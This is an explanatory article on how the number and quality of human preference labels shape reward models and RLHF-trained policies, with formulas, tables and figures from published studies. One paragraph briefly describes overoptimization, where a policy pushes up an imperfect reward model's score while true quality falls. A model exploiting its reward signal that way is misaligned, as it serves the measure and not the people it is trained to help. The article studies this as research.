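# How the quantity and quality of human preference labels affect reward models and the policies trained on them

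## How human comparisons become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but a person can usually say which of two answers is better. Annotators, many of them paid contractors, make thousands of these choices. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce answers that score well.

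OpenAI's InstructGPT made this the standard recipe for chat assistants in 2022, and it has since become one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance against the solution to a mathematics problem. Most of the recent innovation is in training on checkable answers, but preference labels still matter for tone, style and the many other qualities that no program can check. Some of those labels now come from models instead of people, a practice called AI feedback. The proportion from each source in the latest models is not public.

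### From a choice to a score

Much of the early evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI study with 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one comparison, which the researchers picked at random, a pet owner writes that the local fleas have survived every treatment except a drug named Comfortis, and asks whether the drug is safe. According to summary A, fleas are developing resistance to most products, including Comfortis. According to summary B, nothing has worked and Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both summaries are slightly wrong, but an annotator has to pick one. The prompt, the two summaries and the annotator's choice make up one comparison, or preference label.

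The annotators in that study marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which option they chose. Other projects collect rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, had annotators rank four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but the information in those pairs overlaps heavily, so the number of comparisons in a dataset can overstate how much independent judgement went into it.

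The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

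where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores counts: adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one, and grows steadily when the order is wrong.

| Score gap | Predicted share who prefer the higher answer | Loss if the annotator chose the higher answer | Loss if the annotator chose the lower answer |
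|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose the reward model currently scores flea summary A one point above B, which predicts that 73% of annotators would choose A. If an annotator chooses B, the update raises B's score and lowers A's by an amount proportional to 0.73, the probability the model had given to A. If the annotator chooses A, the update widens the gap, but in proportion to only 0.27. Over 100 similar comparisons that split 73 to 27 in favour of A, the updates cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at one point. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising this loss moves the predicted win probabilities toward the win rates in the human data. In practice most pairs have only one label, so the model has to infer the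 win rate from similar pairs.

### From a score to a policy

With a reward model, developers can improve the policy's answers without collecting more human comparisons. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires n times the computation for every answer.

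The classic way to change the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in better-than-expected answers more likely and those in worse-than-expected answers less likely. It trains on each batch several times, which saves computation but could change the policy too much. PPO therefore stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value at the start of the round.

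Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million summaries, about 15 for every human comparison they had collected. An error in the reward model therefore enters the policy's training many times over. The reward model is also most reliable on answers like the ones annotators saw, and a policy in training drifts away from those. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

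With β at 0.05, the value in the summarisation study, an answer that has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start of training loses about 0.23 points. The average of that log ratio over the trained policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n sampling, researchers calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The distance matters because too much training against an imperfect reward model leads to overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

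A different approach drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised reward above and worked out which policy maximises it: the starting policy, with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Run backwards, that relation lets one read a score off any policy. The score of an answer is β times the log ratio of its new to its old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains goes straight into the logistic loss:

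loss = −log σ(β log[new/old probability of chosen] − β log[new/old probability of rejected])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on policies of up to 6 billion parameters. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO with a reward model did better. Both methods depend on the labels, but a wrong label affects the policy directly under DPO and through whatever the reward model generalised from it under PPO.

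### Why 70% can be a good score

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used to train it) in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The comparable figure for people is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two judges pick the same answer. Random guessing would give 50% on either measure.

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Published accuracies often lie between 65% and 75%, which is low compared with image classifiers. If 70% of annotators would choose summary A and 30% would choose summary B, the best possible prediction is A, and it will be wrong about 30% of the time even with more data or a larger model.

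The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. How much the reward models could still improve depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose every pair has a clearly better answer and each annotator carelessly misses it 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 73% of pairs, but a reward model that always picks the better answer would match 84% of labels, more than 11 points above the InstructGPT models. If annotators are instead careful, but unanimous on only 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they again agree on 73% of pairs. In that case no reward model could match more than 73% of labels, and the InstructGPT models would have almost no room to improve.

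Real datasets probably fall between these two cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with an annotator about as often as another annotator did, while a group of annotators did better. Groups would have no such advantage if every disputed pair were an even split. On news articles, which the reward model was not trained on, it matched 66.5% of annotators' choices, and annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Its accuracy was therefore good for that material, but would be poor on a dataset where annotators agree 90% of the time.

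Accuracy also depends on whose choices are in the test set. When the InstructGPT researchers trained reward models on four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% on annotators from the training groups. Reward models partly learn the habits of particular annotators. Accuracy also ignores how far apart two answers' scores are. A preferred answer that scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one that scores 3 higher, although PPO's updates depend on the size of the difference.

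### Mistakes and differences of taste

Label noise means labels that differ from a chosen reference judgement. Experimenters usually create it artificially. For example, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons, called the flip rate. Noise is clearly defined in this setup because the original labels serve as the reference, but with real annotators it is often unclear what the reference should be.

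*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from meaningful disagreement by cause. Lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative slips produce noise, which better procedures can remove. Disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience is information about those people, and the paper argues for recording it. The two can be hard to tell apart, as an example from the Reddit study shows. A woman who grew up without her mother writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers the dress and the trouble with her bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three the accurate one. The guidelines asked for both coverage and accuracy but left the trade-off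 between them to be worked out in practice, so it is hard to call either group mistaken.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such splits are in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or forgiven, were a factor in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. These shares are rough, since the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about causes, but taste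 and vague prompts were clearly more common causes than errors.

The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish annotator error from real differences in preference. A 70-30 split produces the same target gap between two responses' rewards whether three annotators in ten were tired or three in ten like short answers. In theory, the gap at least shrinks when annotators are divided. But Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models separated the pairs annotators disagreed on about as decisively as the pairs they agreed on, even with every individual label in the training data. Training a policy on such scores pushes it strongly toward one side of a question on which its users differ.

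### Simulating the annotators

Human labels are expensive, and they record which answer somebody chose, not how good it was. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided both problems with a simulation. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a small model, they could check the gold score at every step. The method makes large, controlled experiments affordable. However, the gold model doesn't tire or contradict itself as human annotators do, and it only imitates human judgement.

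### Two ways to spend a labelling budget

Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per pair because they wanted as many pairs as possible. With the same money, they could have had three annotators label each pair and covered a third as many pairs, or hired fewer, more skilled annotators. Anyone who pays for preference data faces this choice, which divides the subject into two questions: how much the reward model and the policy improve with more labels, and how much they improve with better ones.

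## How reward-model accuracy rises with the number of comparisons

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each measured how much more accurately a reward model predicts human choices when it is trained on more comparisons. In the three studies that give a figure, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds between one and two percentage points of accuracy. The studies agree much less about the effect of the reward model's size, which mattered more than the amount of data in one study and less in the other two. Language models were far weaker then than they are today, so the exact figures are dated, but they are still the most direct measurements of how additional human labels affect a reward model.

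### Four measurements on human labels

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of their Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of the parameters raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, the eightfold increase in comparisons adds a little over three points, and the 81-fold increase in parameters adds more than eleven.

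These reward models started from language models already trained to summarise Reddit posts, and were trained on each comparison once. The order of the comparisons and the random starting values of the scoring layer both affected accuracy, so the researchers trained with three to ten random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on a development set.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) found almost the reverse. The WebGPT model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web, quoted passages from the pages it visited and wrote answers with references. Annotators compared pairs of these answers, nearly all of them to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Of about 21,500 comparisons, the researchers used 16,000 for training and 5,500 for evaluation. If annotators judged two answers equally good, the researchers trained the reward model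 on that pair with a 50-50 label.

Doubling the number of comparisons here raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4. The trend with model size was also noisier and was based on just three sizes: 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model has 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, but at 0.4 points per doubling, that adds only about three points, less than doubling the data twice would add.

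At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether they should invest in a larger dataset or in larger models. Their crowdworkers held conversations with an AI assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and summarised the results on this helpfulness data in a formula:

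accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would score 72%, and the other two terms adjust that figure for smaller or larger models and datasets.

Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. With base 10, the gains would be roughly 0.5 and 0.2 points. The natural logarithm is much more likely, because elsewhere in their appendices the researchers write log(64) ≈ 4.2, which is true only in that base. On that assumption, the accuracy of a reward model with 52 billion parameters would rise from 68.4% with 10,000 comparisons to 71.5% with 80,000. In any base,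 doubling the data raises accuracy about twice as much as doubling the parameters.

Bai and colleagues trained on the comparisons in a single pass, at a fixed learning rate, and measured accuracy along the way. The accuracy after 20,000 comparisons, for example, serves as an estimate of the accuracy from a dataset of that size. Unlike OpenAI, they therefore did not need a separate training run for each dataset size.

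Their formula does not carry over to other data. On a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the trend was still roughly log-linear but less regular. The researchers attributed this to the harmlessness data being very different, since crowdworkers had tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply. They found no simple trend when they trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Accuracy behaved quite differently in models with a few hundred million parameters than in models with a few billion. They wondered whether this was related to the model that generated the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters, but did not test the idea.

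Meta had by far the most data. For its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, it collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own in 14 weekly batches and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing total. Larger reward models were generally more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the last batch. Meta published the accuracy curves but did not calculate the gain from each doubling of the data.

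Meta's curves also differ slightly from the others because some of their rise may come from a closer match between the training data and the test set, rather than from the number of comparisons. Each week, annotators compared answers from the latest chat models, and the test set held 1,000 comparisons from every weekly batch. Training a reward model on more batches therefore gave it more examples and also covered more of the recent kinds of answers in the test set.

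| Study | Task | Comparisons used for training | Reward-model parameters | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Answers with web references | Up to 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
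| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Helpful conversation | Up to about 91,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 point (natural logarithm) | 0.5 points (natural logarithm) |
| Meta's Llama 2, 2023 | Helpful and safe conversation | 5,561 to 1.4 million | Up to 70 billion | No figure; still rising | No figure; larger models better |

The two OpenAI teams write these gains with a percent sign, and percentage points are the natural reading.

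### What a constant gain per doubling means

A curve is log-linear if it becomes a straight line on an axis that gives every doubling the same width. As a formula,

accuracy = a + b × log₂(number of comparisons)

where b is the gain per doubling and a sets the height of the line. With the 1.1 points of the summarisation study, going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 adds 1.1 points. The next 1.1 points take another 16,000 comparisons, and the 1.1 after that take 32,000. A batch of 1,000 new comparisons adds about 0.19 points to a dataset of 8,000 but only 0.02 points to a dataset of 64,000. At a fixed price per label, each further point of accuracy costs nearly twice as much as the one before.

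As Meta's dataset grew, each doubling soon required far more comparisons. The second batch, of 17,072 comparisons, quadrupled the total, or doubled it twice, in one week. The fourteenth batch was almost fifteen times as large, at 249,356, but increased the total by only 21%, a little over a quarter of a doubling. The dataset doubled eight times from the first batch to the last. The final four batches contained more than half of all the comparisons but accounted for only 1.15 of those doublings.

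Accuracy roughly follows this curve, but the reason is less clear. A plausible explanation is that some preferences show up in almost every comparison and others in very few. A few thousand pairs are probably enough for the reward model to learn that annotators dislike a summary that misses the point of the post. To learn how they weigh a false claim about a flea drug against a missing detail, the model needs pairs with a similar trade-off, and those make up a small part of any dataset. Each doubling of the dataset would then cover rarer cases, which decide fewer test pairs per added label.

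### Why the studies disagree about model size

On the Reddit summaries, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy as much as multiplying the number of comparisons by 3.1. The equivalent multiple was 1.4 for Anthropic's assistant and 1.2 for WebGPT. The studies differ in several respects, so it is uncertain which difference explains the variation.

The gains may differ partly because the studies covered different ranges of model size. If extra parameters help less as models grow, a study of larger models will find a smaller gain. Stiennon and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, while almost half of WebGPT's doublings are above that size. But Bai and colleagues started at 13 million parameters, much lower than either OpenAI team, and still found a gain of only half a point per doubling, so the range of sizes alone cannot explain the difference.

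Anthropic's odd result on the summary data suggests that accuracy on those comparisons may change sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The original study's models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, so they would include sizes on both sides of the change. The 1.8 points per doubling would then be an average over a jump, and a poor guide to what happens above 13 billion. This is speculative, since Stiennon and colleagues summarised their curves with a single slope and mentioned no jump.

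The amount of data also affects the slope a study reports. WebGPT's reward models had at most 16,000 comparisons, near the bottom of the range the summarisation study covered. If the gain per doubling shrinks as datasets grow, as it eventually must, a study with less data will report a steeper slope. WebGPT's 1.8 points and Anthropic's 1.0 could then come from different parts of similar curves.

The reward models also differed in how they were trained before their first human label. OpenAI's had been trained to perform the task by imitating human summaries or human web searches. Anthropic's had gone through an extra stage of training on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so they could already predict roughly which texts people prefer. This earlier training raises accuracy most when human labels are few, which makes the rest of the curve flatter. In *WorldPM*, Wang,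 Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on forum votes first and then on human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Training on forum votes helped more when human data was scarce, with gains of over 10% on some tests. By the same reasoning, reward models built on today's language models probably start with higher accuracy than those of 2020 and improve less from their first few thousand labels.

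The task itself probably contributes. Annotators could judge a WebGPT answer by checking its claims against the quoted passages, without researching the subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that a clear procedure like this raises agreement between annotators and so makes better use of the data. Judging a summary of somebody's relationship troubles depends more on taste, and the reward model has to compare the summary with the post to find omissions and errors. A larger model may help more with this than with matching claims to quotations, but none of the studies isolated the effect.

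A developer therefore cannot tell from the table whether to spend money on more labels or more parameters. Across the three studies, the gain from data varies by a factor of less than two, while the gain from parameters varies by a factor of more than four.

### Where the line has to bend

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because the line would eventually pass 100%. It would reach the limit set by annotator disagreement long before that. In the summarisation study, two annotators chose the same summary in 72% of the training pairs. As with InstructGPT, the limit depends on why they disagreed. It is 72% if every disagreement came from an evenly split pair, and about 83% if every one was a careless mistake. The real limit should lie between these figures.

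A reward model can score higher on a selected test set without having learned anything more. When Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models, they kept only the validation labels that annotators had given with high confidence. They set the confidence threshold at a level where they expected the labels to agree with their own judgement 80% of the time.

Agreement between two groups of people, by contrast, doesn't limit how accurately a model can predict one group's choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, although the formula gives reward-model accuracies of up to 72%. About 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of the data in the early phase, so the reward models had many examples from which to learn those workers' habits. The 63% figure also comes from only about 320 pairs, on which the reward model was several points less accurate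 than on the full test set.

Because the limit is uncertain, so is the point at which the curve starts to flatten. Early measurements are little help in locating that point, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 66% with 8,000 comparisons. In one scenario, its accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points with every doubling of the comparisons, indefinitely. In the other, its accuracy can never exceed 78%, and each doubling closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

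| Comparisons | Constant gain of 1.1 points | Limit of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 16,000 | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| 32,000 | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| 64,000 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 1 million | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| 16 million | 78.1% | 74.2% |

Across the range that Stiennon and colleagues studied, the two scenarios differ by about a tenth of a point, which is too small for any experiment of this kind to detect. Even with WebGPT's 5,500 test comparisons, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 0.6 points from sampling alone. The difference becomes visible only at around a million comparisons, and by 16 million the straight line is above the limit that the other curve is still approaching. A good log-linear fit over three doublings is therefore weak evidence about how accuracy will change over the next five.

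Meta's data extends past a million comparisons, and its accuracy curves had not flattened, which is the best evidence that human labels keep helping at that scale. But the final four batches only slightly more than doubled the number of comparisons. If accuracy rose about one point per doubling, as in Anthropic's data, the reward models improved by little more than a point over those weeks, and half that gain would have been hard to tell apart from it. Meta would have needed roughly another 1.4 million comparisons to settle whether the gain per doubling had begun to shrink.

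The limit can also change during data collection. Meta's annotators marked how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. The final helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of choices where one answer was significantly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, for an average of 63.2%. As the chat models improved, more pairs fell into the negligible group. Overall accuracy on new comparisons can therefore stay flat or fall while the reward model gets better at every kind of pair.

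Researchers can cover a wider range of dataset sizes by using a model in place of human annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons, or nine doublings. The experiment measured how good an answer best-of-n sampling could find with the trained reward model, rather than the reward model's accuracy. A gold reward model scored the answers, and the results are for the most favourable n up to 8,192. The paper's theory predicts that this quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that each doubling adds slightly less than the one before and the ninth adds about three quarters as much as the first. This curve fitted the results very well, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), but a plain logarithm, in which every doubling adds the same amount, reached 0.990.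 Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted far worse, at 0.571. The data therefore clearly shows diminishing returns per label, but even over nine doublings it hardly distinguishes constant gains per doubling from slowly shrinking ones.

### Human-label curves from 2025

More recent studies use far more human labels than the datasets of 2020 and 2021 contained, although their measurements are in different units. The largest uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two language models and vote for the better answer. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of six sizes, from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 1.5 million of these votes and tested them on 41,507 others. Predictions improved with more votes and with larger models. The researchers describe the improvement as a power law, the same kind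 of curve that describes how language models improve with data.

Unlike ordinary reward models, their models read only the prompt, not the answers, and estimate how well each of 130 language models would respond to it. They might, for example, score one language model highest for a request for a suspenseful story and another for a calculation. They cannot detect a bad answer from a usually strong language model, which limits how many votes they could ever predict correctly. More votes could still help them, as they help reward models, because each doubling covers rarer kinds of prompt.

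Frick and colleagues also report validation loss instead of accuracy, and loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 70% of voters prefer answer A. A model that gives A a 60% chance of winning a vote has an average loss of 0.632, and one that gives it a 70% chance has a loss of 0.611. Both predict A and are right 70% of the time. The second model's more realistic probabilities are an improvement for anyone who trains a policy on the scores, but the lower loss cannot go into a table of accuracy points gained per doubling of the comparisons.

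*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives a second example. It combines several basic reward models, weighting them differently for each user. On PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, performance rose consistently with both the amount of training data and the size of the network. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model's scores separate two classes across all thresholds, with 0.5 expected by chance. This result also supports the older finding that more data improves reward models, but it does not give a comparable rate of improvement.

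Both results come from training and testing on the same kind of data, people's recorded preferences. Results differ when the training labels come from a different source. Using 15 million pairs built from forum votes, Wang and colleagues found steady gains at spotting flawed answers, but no trend on tests of subjective preference.

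## When more comparisons do not help: source, difficulty and curation

The early studies added more comparisons of one kind and tested the reward model on the same kind. Developers today can combine dozens of public datasets, with answers from different models and labels from different people, and they want a reward model that also works on prompts unlike those in the data. Under these conditions, the number of comparisons is a poor guide to the reward model's quality. In one experiment, 10,000 comparisons helped more than 140,000 from a different dataset, and in a second experiment, 12 million extra pairs did not help.

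### The test has to match the data

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four public datasets, which ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, LMSYS consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety. In UltraFeedback, language models produced both the answers and the labels. The reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

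On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, accuracy rose with dataset size. SafeRLHF gained most, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the reward model, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones. HH-RLHF was more repetitive, and 10% to 25% of it was enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. This is close to the curve from the early studies, so it does not show an early plateau. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, 95% of that is 66.5%. The difference is 3.5 points over two to three doublings, or one to two points per doubling.

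But on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every size, UltraFeedback was best on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. On this test, 10,000 SafeRLHF comparisons beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently because of the safety questions.

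A wider survey also found that how well a dataset ranked depended on the test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and scored them all on seven benchmarks. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, at 69.4%, but tied for 30th on the average of the seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 average for the best single dataset.

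Training on the wrong data can make a reward model worse than guessing. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a reward model trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF agreed with only 41.9% of Arena votes. Anthropic's researchers had seen this in 2022, when they kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the split between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. The better reply in the harmlessness data is often a refusal, while in the helpfulness data it is usually the one that does what the user asked, so a model trained on one kind learns a rule that fails on the other.

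Larger models handled mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model trained on 40% of the available data matched 67.8% of human choices on harmlessness and 66.4% on helpfulness when it was trained on each separately, but 62.6% on the combined data.

### Newer answers and harder pairs

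Comparisons also go out of date, because an improving policy drifts away from the answers that annotators compared.

Anthropic's researchers tested the value of fresh comparisons with two helpfulness datasets of equal size. The first held about 44,000 comparisons of answers from an early assistant. The second held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 of answers from RLHF policies that the team updated roughly every week. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second dataset.

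Size cannot explain that result, but freshness may not fully explain it either. The mixed dataset was more varied as well as more recent. Its later labels may also have been better, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and the researchers thought the group's judgement had probably improved.

Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on the fresh comparisons. It matched annotators' choices in 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% between best-of-n answers and 67% between answers from recent policies. Lower accuracy may not mean worse data, because choices become less predictable when both answers are good, as in Meta's data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the better answer 74% of the time if it scores 1.05 higher, and 67% of the time if it scores 0.71 higher. Even a reward model with perfect scores would therefore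 lose seven points of accuracy if the typical gap shrank by a third, from 1.05 to 0.71.

Harder comparisons are often the ones that matter for training a policy. If a reward model has learned only that clear answers beat muddled ones, it will correctly predict most choices between answers from early in training, but the policy soon stops writing muddled answers. PPO then pushes the policy toward whichever clear answers the reward model scores higher, and the reward model can learn which of them should score higher only from comparisons between clear answers.

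A pair can also be too hard. If annotators are evenly split, the label is effectively random and gives the reward model no information about which answer to prefer. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a way to choose pairs of moderate difficulty. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, had it judge other pairs eight times each, and selected 5,000 that it got right between two and six times for the next stage of training. The model has little to learn from a pair it always gets right, and a pair it always gets wrong may be mislabeled.

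Cruder signs of difficulty matter less. Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs with dissimilar answers to training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to larger ones. In forum data, the vote margin between replies also made little difference. Wang and colleagues' reward model matched 63.1% of Arena votes when trained on replies whose net votes differed by only one or two, and 62.5% when the difference was at least eleven.

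### Ten thousand careful comparisons

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a small dataset that produced a better reward model than larger ones did. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, and at least three annotators rated every answer for helpfulness and four other qualities. The team and its contractor then discarded about half of the annotations. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the rest, scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 79.1% with the Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% with HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times as large as HelpSteer2, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, for which a single annotator rated each answer.

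These datasets differed in almost everything except the base model. HelpSteer2 had answers from newer and more varied models, and most of its prompts came from real ChatGPT users. The team also searched for the best weighting of the five ratings, which raised a larger reward model's score by about one point. HelpSteer2 scored lower than HH-RLHF (66.5% versus 68.8%) on Prior Sets, an optional part of RewardBench made up of older preference data.

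HelpSteer2 did less well in the survey of 39 datasets, where it came 24th with an average of 63.6, about five points behind a collection of 700,000 pairs. Its lead over the original HelpSteer on RewardBench was 4.9 points, compared with the 22.7 that NVIDIA had measured. Liu and colleagues used much smaller base models than NVIDIA and an ordinary pairwise loss, which does not use HelpSteer2's separate ratings. Both results can therefore be correct, but they show that the advantage of a small, carefully made dataset depends heavily on how developers train and test with it.

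### Fifteen million forum votes

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues turned forum votes into comparisons by treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. They first compared sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, matched 62.8% of Arena votes and scored 84.4% on RewardBench. The corresponding figures were 60.2% and 69.0% for Quora, and 55.1% and 77.0% for Reddit.

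The topic mattered little. Votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave almost the same results on general tests as votes from the whole network, including 62.9% on Arena votes. This is consistent with the finding that the data must match the test, but it suggests that matching what people reward, such as correct or safe answers, matters more than matching the topic.

The researchers then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, and the value of extra data depended on the kind of test:

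| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer with a planted error or off-topic content | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Recognise the correct answer in areas such as code, mathematics and science | The largest model improved on all six tests, the middle one slightly on two, the smallest on none |
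| Subjective | Predict what crowdworkers, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | No downward trend in loss at any size |

Length explains part of the results on the subjective tests. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed roughly the same and the second slowly rose, so the model came to rely less on length. Some of the subjective tests favour long answers, so a model loses points on them as it becomes less biased towards length.

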